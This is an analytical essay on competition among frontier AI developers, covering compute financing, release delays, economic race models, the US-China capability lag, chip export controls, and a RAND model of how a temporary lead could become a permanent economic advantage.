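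Buying chips is the slowest step. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, while first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index has changed about every three months. A company that leads for one quarter therefore gets few additional chips from its lead before another overtakes it, so staying near the top for several years matters more.

Borrowing shortens the delay. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for an Anthropic building program announced when the company's annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders committed much of the money before revenue rose sharply in 2026, partly because Broadcom and Google promised to cover some of the losses if payments stopped. Google helped finance a direct competitor of its own AI lab because it also profits from the chips.

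Revenue doesn't follow the rankings closely either. Anthropic took in $4.7 billion in the first three months of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the next three, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). OpenAI was first on the ECI for most of that time. Customers were evidently paying for particular skills and products more than for the highest overall score.

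Higher revenue per chip also lets a leader outbid others for compute. Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic took about 30% of the computing capacity added worldwide in 2026 and will take 40% to 50% in 2027. Some of that capacity comes from competitors that trail them. SpaceXAI has agreed to rent capacity to Anthropic for up to $120.5 billion into 2029. The deal probably earns SpaceX more than its own models could, but it leaves fewer chips for Grok. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. Patel names SpaceX and Meta as the only plausible candidates for third place, because both build data centers before finding tenants and can later choose to use the chips themselves. His list omits Google, which probably used almost as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025.

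The same loop can run backwards. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter, to $16.96 billion according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), after more than doubling in the second. By then it had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, roughly a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company also had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it is in no immediate danger. But if demand stopped growing, its commitments to pay for future chips would leave less money for research. Google and Meta could keep spending through a slump because they have large advertising profits.

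### What safety delays cost

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead, about a month after the earlier model was due.

A company that postpones a release loses sales, but its researchers can keep working and may even use the model themselves. A halt in training also delays the next model. Patel mentions that OpenAI stopped training for two weeks and kept an Astra model from wide use inside the company, which would have slowed its research.

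At Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year on the ECI, a company gains about half a point in two weeks, or a little over one point if it moves twice as fast. Apart from the jump with o1-mini, new leaders were 0.3 to 2.8 points ahead of the old ones. A two-week delay can therefore decide which company is first in a given month, but it wouldn't let Google, Meta or SpaceXAI make up the roughly eight points by which they trailed in July.

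Longer delays could leave the leaders with less money for compute. Patel argues that when leaders hold back their best models, competitors' products look better by comparison, so the leaders earn less per megawatt and can't pay as much for chips. OpenAI's month-long delay doesn't seem to have had a visible effect of this kind, since GPT-6.2 Astra ranked near the top of both indexes.

### Economic models of a race

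Economists have studied when a leader in research pulls away and when a follower overtakes it. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Christopher Harris and John Vickers modeled two firms advancing step by step toward a prize that only the first to arrive wins. A follower far enough behind gives up because it knows the leader would outspend it if necessary. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), they let luck affect each step. The follower then keeps trying, but the leader still invests more because it is nearer the prize. Both invest most when they are close together.

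AI companies earn money while they compete and have no agreed finishing line. *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (1993), by Budd, Harris and Vickers, is closer to their situation. In its model, two firms earn profits that depend on the gap between them, and each invests to move the gap in its favor. The gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' combined profits, though other effects can outweigh this.

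Suppose, for example, that the leader is one step ahead, and the next advance will either put it two steps ahead or let the follower draw level. If the firms are level, each earns $3 billion. If the leader is two steps ahead, it earns $11 billion and the follower earns $1 billion. The leader therefore has $8 billion at stake and the follower only $2 billion, so the leader invests more. Now suppose level firms earn $6 billion each, and a two-step gap gives the leader $9 billion and the follower $2 billion. The leader then has $3 billion at stake and the follower $4 billion, so the follower has more reason to invest. The results differ because a two-step gap raises combined profits in the first case (from $6 billion to $12 billion) and lowers them in the second (from $12 billion to $11 billion).

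Patel argues that competitive rivals reduce what a leader can earn per megawatt, which suggests the first case. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both prospered with neither far ahead of the other. Their combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). In a market growing that fast, a follower has plenty to gain from catching up with the leader.

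In *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992), Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt reached the opposite result from Harris and Vickers. In their model, an outsider always makes the next breakthrough and leapfrogs the leader. Anyone can study the best existing technology and build directly on it. The leader has less reason than an outsider to try, because a new product would replace one it already profits from.

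The two results differ because they assume different starting points for a follower's next success. In the races of Harris and Vickers, a firm builds on its own past progress, so a follower must cover the ground the leader has already covered. In Aghion and Howitt's model, a follower starts from the leader's position. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2001), by Aghion, Harris, Howitt and Vickers, makes an assumption between these two. A follower must catch up before it can compete for the lead, but imitation helps it catch up. Firms are then level more often, and fear of a close rival drives them to do more research.

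Competition at the frontier since 2024 looks most like this last model. Judging by public AI models, each company that took first place on the ECI was at most 6.5 points behind the leader just before the release that put it there, so none came from far behind, as an outsider would in the 1992 model. Leaders have also kept investing in research instead of relying on their existing products. Anthropic, for example, continued to devote most of its compute spending to research while its sales grew 14-fold in a year.

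Automated research makes the competition more like the races modeled by Harris and Vickers, in which the leader invests more even though research costs both firms the same. An AI company with a better internal model has a further advantage because it also gets more research from each chip. If the company keeps that model to itself, a follower has to build its own before it can work at the same pace. If the leader sells the model, or someone copies the method behind it, the follower can start much closer to the leader. A new method could still change the order, as reasoning models might have done in 2024, but OpenAI, which released the first one, was only about a point behind at the time.

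## Could the gap between the United States and China widen?

The gap could widen a good deal if AI takes over most AI research within the next few years, because American developers have access to about ten times as much compute as Chinese ones. If automation takes until well into the 2030s, China may be making enough chips by then to keep up or pull ahead. Chinese models are currently somewhere between two and ten months behind, and measures differ on whether the lag is growing.

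### Why estimates of the lag differ

Epoch AI's average of seven months covers 2023 to 2025, when the lag ranged from four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model's score on the ECI and counted back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher. It treated scores within one point as equal. Scores usually rise 14 points a year, so this rule shortens the lag by almost a month.

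Raschka measures the lag on the day a model's weights are released, when the lag is at a low point. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on July 27. If no other open-weight model passed it, the lag then grew to about 195 days before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights cut it to 64 on November 4, and it averaged almost five months over that period. Moonshot had already launched K3.1 Pro on October 24, according to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentary. The launch date is better for comparing countries, and the lag on that day was 53 days.

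The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, even unintentionally. The gap on a single index can also change quickly. 佘 reports that in October Artificial Analysis expected K3.1 Pro to narrow the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. A month later K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind, because Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Artificial Analysis had changed its set of tests.

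Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives a much-quoted figure of 2.7% for the gap between the top American and Chinese models. The Next Web (2026) reports the underlying scores, which come from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464. With a 39-point lead, voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

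The gap on Arena was again 39 points in November, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 and Kimi K3, the best Chinese model, at 1,488, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Kimi K3 was still 15 points below Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out in February, so the lag was more than eight months. Arena scores rise slowly, so a gap of under 3% can mean a lag this long. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, had the same score as Opus 4.6, although it is far stronger on other indexes.

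Kimi K3 divided opinion when it appeared in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it did well at front-end coding and ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking, while costing 40% less. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had caught up.

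Government testers found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was far behind the strongest American models in cyber skills, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In tests on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the American models ran code of their choice on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The tests were preliminary and covered no other skills. The testers didn't estimate the lag in months, but Chris McGuire put it at about six in the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

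Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open models, estimated in September that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the estimate is based on the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Mozilla calculates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in roughly a year, but a few strong closed releases could change that projection.

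| Measure | Period | Lag of Chinese or open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Arena, users' votes | November 2026 | More than 8 months |
| Raschka, general index | December 2026 | About 3 months |

None of these figures counts unreleased models. As the policy researcher Lennart Heim told TIME, "The best metrics are the numbers we don't have."

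The figures are also backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 contrasts them with a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. On the ECI, for example, Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind the best American model at the end of July. A Chinese developer gaining 14 points a year would need about four and a half months to match that model's score, and one gaining 7 points a year would need about nine months. The realistic pace depends on the resources Chinese developers will have.

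### Who has the chips

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, five times China's 15%. IFP now estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China.

The difference in production is much larger. IFP puts American and allied output of AI computing power at 50 to 100 times China's. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Google's and Amazon's chips add to the American total.

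IFP's two ratios imply that foreign chips supply roughly 80% to 90% of the compute Chinese developers use, because American developers can use only ten times as much compute as Chinese ones even though the production ratio is 50 to 100. The calculation is rough because production is a yearly figure and developers also use chips from earlier years. But it means American policy can affect most of China's supply.

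IFP lists four ways in which Chinese developers get these chips:

- The US government has approved some sales, including Nvidia's H200.
- Smugglers bring in others.
- Chip factories such as TSMC's and Samsung's may be producing for Chinese front companies in third countries.
- Chinese companies rent the most powerful American chips in foreign data centers. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia GB300s in Thailand.

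The rental route arose from an unclear rule. In October 2023 the US government banned exports of advanced chips to third countries for companies based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the ban didn't explicitly cover a foreign data center that kept the chips and sold computing time to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of AI chips.

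In November 2026, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued a rule to close this route. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which converts it from the agency's own unit (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). By comparison, OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Exporters also need licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

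The rule leaves some gaps. A Chinese company could rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centers, which would be useful for small experiments and serving customers, but not for one very large training run. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, so officials would have to check what the chips are being used for. Nor does the rule stop approved sales or smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* mentions that Nvidia's B300 chips recently turned up in a data center used by China Telecom.

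Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19 to get a license, so the full effect won't show in new models until well into 2027. Tom's Hardware cites some early signs. Reuters reported that Zhipu had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and Bloomberg reported idle computing capacity in the region. The Tom's Hardware journalist expects the lag to grow from between three and six months to about nine months if better defenses against distillation also hold Chinese developers back, but no measurement supports this projection yet.

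Chinese chips would be a poor replacement for Nvidia's in training. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, where the Ascend has about a fifth of Rubin's. Bandwidth often limits how fast a model can generate text, so Huawei's chips should be closer to Nvidia's at running AI researchers than at training them. But Anthropic notes that China can't yet make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need at scale.

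### Money, people, electricity and data

Chinese companies also spend less on AI chips. The AI Futures Project reports that they spent about a quarter as much as American companies in 2025, and estimates that sanctions raised the price they paid for compute by 60%. At that price, they could buy less than a sixth as much compute as American companies. Without sanctions, the same budgets would still have bought only a quarter as much. Sanctions may also explain some of the low spending, since companies have less reason to budget for chips they can't buy. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan named both export controls and limited capital as constraints on Chinese labs, particularly startups.

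China trains many AI researchers, but a large number of them work for American institutions. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount. Qian also says Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs do, a much bigger difference than Epoch AI found for junior researchers.

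These figures describe people who had already moved. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports Stanford's finding that far fewer technology experts are now moving to the United States. If this continues, it will gradually weaken an American advantage, though it will matter less for AI research as AI systems take over more of the work.

Electricity is China's clearest advantage. China generated more than twice as much as the United States last year and added more than 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025, according to IFP. In the United States, new transmission lines take about ten years to plan, permit and build, and local opposition blocked or delayed dozens of data center projects in the first quarter of 2026. Qian replies that power can't make up for missing chips, which is true as long as chips are the scarcer input. But if China could make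 plenty of less efficient chips, cheap electricity would make them much more useful. A power shortage could also leave American chips idle.

Data probably gives neither country a large advantage at present. Qian points out that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so developers in both countries train on much the same internet text. *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, says China has better long-term prospects. As factories adopt AI, they produce data that developers can use to improve their models, and chip controls are poorly suited to stopping this. Such data should help most with robots and industrial software, but it's less clear that it would help a model do AI research.

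### From compute to months of lead

IFP attributes America's current lead of about eight months to its tenfold advantage in compute. It thinks tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise that advantage to well over a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. Stopping distillation could add about seven more months, and in the best case the lead would exceed two years. IFP recommends all these measures. The seven-month figure comes from an unnamed "US industry estimate", and American developers would benefit from a crackdown on distillation.

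A simple calculation gives a similar figure for the effect of compute. Suppose Chinese developers learn every new method as soon as American developers do, but have a tenth of the compute. They can match a given American model once better methods and additional chips have together increased their effective compute tenfold.

According to IFP, methods may be improving at least tenfold a year, in terms of the compute needed for a given result. If the supply of compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on it has, effective compute grows 40-fold. The follower then makes up a factor of ten in about seven and a half months. The calculation takes longer with the older estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months:

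| Pace at which methods improve | Lead from 10 times the compute | Lead from 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 7.5 months | 15 months |
| Halving every eight months | 11 months | 23 months |

IFP's other figures are harder to reconcile with this. If distillation now shortens the lead by seven months, a tenfold compute advantage must be worth 15 months without distillation, which is more than either row gives. A lead of over two years would then need more than nine additional months from chip controls, which is more than "several" usually suggests. The effects of chip controls and a crackdown on distillation may also overlap. IFP argues that a developer with less compute has to train smaller models, which gain less from distillation. If so, tighter chip controls would already reduce the benefit of distillation, leaving less for a crackdown to remove.

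The lead in time that a compute advantage gives also depends on the pace of research. If AI doubled that pace so that methods improved a hundredfold a year, and followers still learned the new methods immediately, a tenfold compute advantage would amount to a lead of less than five months, though the gap in capability would stay the same. But if American companies kept the new methods secret, Chinese developers would have to find them with a tenth of the compute, and both the time lag and the capability gap could grow.

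### Anthropic's two scenarios

In its paper on 2028, Anthropic describes two possible outcomes. In the first, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls, stops distillation and speeds up the adoption of AI in democracies. This could give it a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the second, the United States does none of this, and Chinese developers reach or nearly reach the frontier, partly with American chips, and may overtake American ones.

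Anthropic expects a lead to build on itself as models do more of the research, and concludes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage".

The gap could widen only if the better algorithms stay with the company that found them. Anthropic says Chinese developers have stayed close partly by distilling American models. Even with perfect secrecy, a software lead grows without limit only if the returns parameter r is at least 1.

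Anthropic and IFP also disagree about how much tighter controls would achieve. Anthropic cites a study in which stronger restrictions on Chinese access to American compute would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. IFP estimates that the ratio is already about 10 and expects it to rise well above 100 if its proposals on chips and chipmaking equipment succeed. The study may count compute differently, but if its figure is also right under IFP's definition, tighter controls would mainly preserve the existing advantage, and most of a longer lead would have to come from stopping distillation.

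Anthropic would benefit commercially from the policies it proposes. They would weaken competitors that sell cheaper models and leave more chips for American companies, including Anthropic, which is short of chips.

Some executives at Chinese labs share this concern. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap may be widening, and Anthropic cites others who worry about falling further behind for lack of compute. Wanting more chips gives them a reason to emphasize the shortage. But they also need to convince investors and customers that their models are competitive, so I would give these admissions more weight than official statements of confidence.

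### Why the AI Futures Project expected a small lead

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, also thinks that compute gives the United States an advantage. But in its scenario, China stays only three to six months behind through 2028, despite having a fifth as many chips.

A single project can't use a whole country's compute. Google, which probably had the most of any American company, had about 15% of the world's advanced AI compute, while OpenAI had 5% to 10% and DeepSeek had barely 1%. In the scenario, China combines two thirds of its chips in one national project, which gives that project 10% of the world's total. The leading American company has 15% to 20%, so its advantage is at most two to one.

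China's recent lag on general measures has been close to the forecast, but its leading developers are still separate companies rather than the national project in the scenario. They have stayed within a few months of the frontier with far less compute than that project, so skill and copying must have helped more than the AI Futures Project assumed. Because the companies are separate, China could still narrow the gap in compute by combining its chips, even if it got no more of them.

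In its forecast, the AI Futures Project gives little weight to the possibility that China has more talented researchers. It reasons that even 1,000 times as much research labor, all at the level of the best human researchers, would make progress only 25 times as fast, because experiments need compute. It therefore argues that having two to four times the talent hardly matters.

That conclusion seems too strong. If the speed of progress follows a power of the amount of labor, and 1,000 times the labor makes progress 25 times as fast, then doubling the labor makes it about 1.4 times as fast and quadrupling it about 1.9 times. The true figures may be lower, since part of the 25-fold gain came from higher quality, but they would still be large enough to affect a lead of a few months. A better reason to discount the advantage is that Chinese labs don't appear to have it, since DeepSeek employs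 so few people.

### How China could keep up

The strongest evidence that the gap may not widen is how little compute China's recent models seem to have needed. In The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis attributes much of Kimi K3's success to a small, very talented team and its research on reinforcement learning, model design and data. He also notes that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad, which was true in July but may change under the new rule.

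佘 sees Kimi K3.1 Pro as proof that Chinese progress doesn't depend entirely on distillation, since Moonshot improved its model after Anthropic had strengthened its defenses. The proof is incomplete, because Moonshot may have collected useful data before then. 佘 also concedes that Chinese developers released no notable flagship for more than two months before K3.1 Pro, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new models.

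ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* predicts that Chinese models will match American ones, even though export controls have slowed China's progress. Controls have less effect on any one training run than on a whole country's AI industry. A developer short of chips can still set aside enough to train one excellent model, but this leaves fewer for serving customers, working on other projects, and running automated AI researchers.

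An American company with ten times as many chips as a Chinese competitor could run ten times as many AI researchers, so it might do more research even if the two companies' models were equally good. A benchmark comparing the models would not show this gap.

### If automation comes before China's chips

The table below uses the AI Futures Project's figures to show why the date of automation matters. The first row takes the upper end of the group's forecast for the leading American company. The other two rows are hypothetical cases in which China makes more chips and still puts two thirds of them into one project. The research advantages come from the square-root formula, with equal human staffs before automation and AI doing all the work afterwards.

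| China's share of world compute | Largest American project | Largest Chinese project | American research advantage before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20% | 10% | 1.4 | 2 |
| 30% | 20% | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 45% | 15% | 30% | 0.7 | 0.5 |

In the first case, automation widens the American lead. In the second, it favors neither side, and in the third, the Chinese project does twice as much research as the American one.

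The AI Futures Project expects that China could make significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s if the United States enforces its export controls as loosely as it did when the forecast appeared. Strict enforcement, extended to chipmaking equipment and components, could delay that until the late 2030s. The main obstacle is extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process for printing the finest chip patterns, because only the Dutch company ASML has built the machines. The AI Futures Project thought the United States had the advantage because it expected the decisive period of automation in 2027 and 2028, but it thinks China would be in a strong position if that period came in the 2030s.

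If AI companies meet their own targets, they would automate AI research before China's chip production takes off. IFP reports that OpenAI aims to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. Both companies have an interest in appearing close to that goal. In a simple forecast by METR, which IFP also cites, AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. China's chip production could take off at about that time under loose enforcement, but several years later under strict enforcement.

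China would also need time to close the gap after its production started growing quickly. If the ratio of American to Chinese compute halved every year, a tenfold gap would take a little over three years to close. If China gained only 25% a year on the United States, it would take about ten years. On the figures that Anthropic cites, Huawei is still falling behind, with output equal to 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

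## Could a temporary lead become permanent?

A temporary lead could become permanent if being ahead made the leader grow faster than its rivals for many years, or if the leader used its lead to take something the rivals could never win back. The most detailed economic model of the first possibility produces a 100-fold income gap in half of its runs, but nearly all of those runs assume that a technology gap widens by itself. Countries without a leading AI developer have some protection because they own much of what an economy run by AI would need. How much depends mostly on how fast the leader could build more factories.

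### The dispute over decisive leads

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one if its technology and other advantages would let it take over the world, whether or not it tries. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, use the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will get such an advantage. One of their examples is a fundraising pitch deck in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. In December 2026, open-weight models were still only a few months behind on general measures.

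Skeptics of the doctrine reply that progress is gradual and spread over many projects, so no single project gets far enough ahead. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a lead could be decisive even if progress is gradual. Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* restates the argument. For much of history, a 30-year lead in technology was probably not enough to defeat everyone else, but from the industrial revolution onward it plausibly was. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then, and leads of that length are fairly common today.

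The review then rejects one step of this argument, because a lead in time shrinks when everyone speeds up, as in the earlier example where both developers doubled their pace at once. If rivals find new ideas ten times as fast, a company needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. So a general speed-up shortens the lead a company has and the lead it needs by about the same amount. The outcome depends on how much of the new progress stays inside the leading company. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead.

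*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) argues that if commercial companies drive AI and armies use similar algorithms, the technology should spread quickly and first movers should find it hard to stay ahead. That argument was about narrow AI, though, and it is weaker when companies keep their best research models to themselves.

### Three gaps

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, studies income instead of conquest. A leader has a "decisive economic advantage" when economic feedback widens its lead faster than the follower can close it. The model contains two economies and tracks three gaps between them:

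- x, the technology gap, is the difference in how productive each unit of labor is, human or AI.
- z, the deployment gap, is the difference in how much AI labor each economy uses.
- h, the hardware gap, is the difference in capacity to run AI.

All three are logarithms of ratios. A gap of 0 means the economies are level, and a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. They change as follows:

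dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, and they last between 3 and 24 months before fading. The term β represents learning from use, since AI that does real work produces data for improving it. Only AI that is running counts, so the formula uses the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps. The term ρ represents the tendency of better AI to get more use. If the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, τ acts as a brake. In the last equation, y is the income gap and μ is how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware. When investment quickly follows productivity and hardware is plentiful, y equals x + z.

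The three λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. If λx is −0.14, the technology gap halves in about five years because the follower copies and learns. If λx is +0.14, the gap doubles in about five years because better AI helps build still better AI. The gap is measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's technology and the follower's, so doubling the gap squares the ratio. A leader whose technology starts out twice as good as the follower's would have technology four times as good after five years and 16 times as good after ten.

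### Where the self-feeding gap comes from

Sytsma lets λx vary between −0.30 and 0.50. The lower limit draws on studies of how fast research loses its value, for which 15% a year is a common assumption. The upper limit comes from a short calculation based on earlier estimates of how much automated research would speed up software progress:

0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

The 1.4 is the yearly growth rate, in logarithms, of software that doubles in efficiency every six months. Sytsma assumes that automation makes this progress four times as fast, so the leader gains an extra three times the old pace, or 4.2. Sytsma then reduces this to an eighth by assuming that half of software progress matters for the technology of the wider economy, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains as a lasting gap after followers have copied what they can.

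The only support for these fractions is an older finding that better algorithms account for 40% to 60% of improvements in frontier AI. That finding doesn't measure their share of progress in the whole economy or how much followers copy. The upper limit would be about 0.2 if a tenth of the extra speed lasted instead of a quarter, and above 1 if half lasted. The model assumes a value for how much followers copy, which is a large part of what people disagree about.

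The calculation also yields a different quantity from the one in the equation. A leader that alone had automated its research would gain about 0.5 a year on the follower, whatever the size of the gap, and would stop gaining once the follower automated too. The model instead multiplies λx by the existing gap, so the lead grows faster as it gets larger and never stops growing.

### Permanent leads without self-improving AI

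Once the head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps close only if two conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0

λx·λz > β·ρ

The first condition requires that the two gaps, on balance, tend to shrink by themselves. The second requires this tendency to be stronger than the loop in which better technology increases use and more use improves technology. In the simulations λz is always negative, so if λx is positive, their product, the left side of the second condition, is negative and the condition fails.

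The condition can also fail when each gap would shrink on its own. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, λx and λz are both −0.15, so each gap alone would halve in under five years. Learning from use (β) is 0.2 and the effect of better technology on use (ρ) is 0.4. The product of λx and λz is 0.0225, which is smaller than the product of β and ρ, 0.08. With plentiful hardware, the gaps would therefore grow by about 13% a year, even though followers copy well and AI doesn't improve itself.

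A shortage of hardware can stop this, because the leader can't use more AI than its chips can run. Growth then depends on a slower loop in which income buys hardware, hardware allows more use, and use improves the technology. If investment responds quickly, the gaps close when λx(λh + μ) is greater than β·μ, provided that λx + λh + μ is negative. In the same case, with λh at −0.15 and μ at 0.05, the left side is 0.015 and the right side is 0.01, so the leader loses its advantage. If the leader reinvests twice as strongly, raising μ to 0.10, the left side falls to 0.0075 and the right side rises to 0.02, and the gaps grow by about 5% a year.

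Scarce chips therefore protect the follower only while the leader reinvests modestly. Anthropic's accounts show a leading company spending a large share of its revenue on compute, but μ describes reinvestment across a whole economy. The low end of Sytsma's range for μ corresponds to spending 0.3% of national income, roughly today's level, and the high end to 10%, which would be a wartime level of spending.

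### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing most of the values at random, with every value in a range equally likely. The table gives the results for the shortest and longest head starts:

| Head start | Investment | Gaps close | Gaps grow, income gap under 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
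| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The gaps close in about a fifth of the runs regardless of the length of the head start, because neither of the two conditions depends on it. A longer head start only makes a growing gap larger by year 20. Runs in the middle group count as divergence, but the leader's income after 20 years is on average just 1.3 times the follower's, which few people would consider decisive.

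To open a 100-fold gap over two decades, the leader's economy has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. Of the 2,024 runs that reached this gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. Reinvestment in hardware caused the gap in another 80, and the loop between technology and use caused it in only two, because growing use usually ran into a shortage of hardware first. Sytsma's shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about ten years to a 100-fold gap with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it.

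These results depend heavily on the range chosen for λx. Five eighths of that range lies above zero, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs assumed a self-feeding technology gap. About 78% of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. Reweighting the same runs to give a self-feeding gap a 20% chance would lower the overall share that reach a 100-fold gap from 51% to about 20%.

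### Can the follower stop it?

Sytsma also tested two responses by the follower, both starting when the leader's income reaches five times its own. "Full-stack denial" combines controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains and building of infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and limits on platforms to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The percentages are the share of runs that would have reached a 100-fold gap but no longer did by year 20:

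| Response | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, self-feeding technology gap | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Containment, self-feeding technology gap | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Denial, no self-feeding gap | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, no self-feeding gap | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

The denial measures work poorly against self-improving AI partly because they are small. Medium denial lowers λx by 0.04 and strong denial by 0.06, but λx can be as high as 0.5, so it usually stays positive and the gap keeps reinforcing itself. A measure that cut λx by 0.3 would work much better, but nobody knows what policy could achieve that. The results without self-improving AI are based on only about 80 runs.

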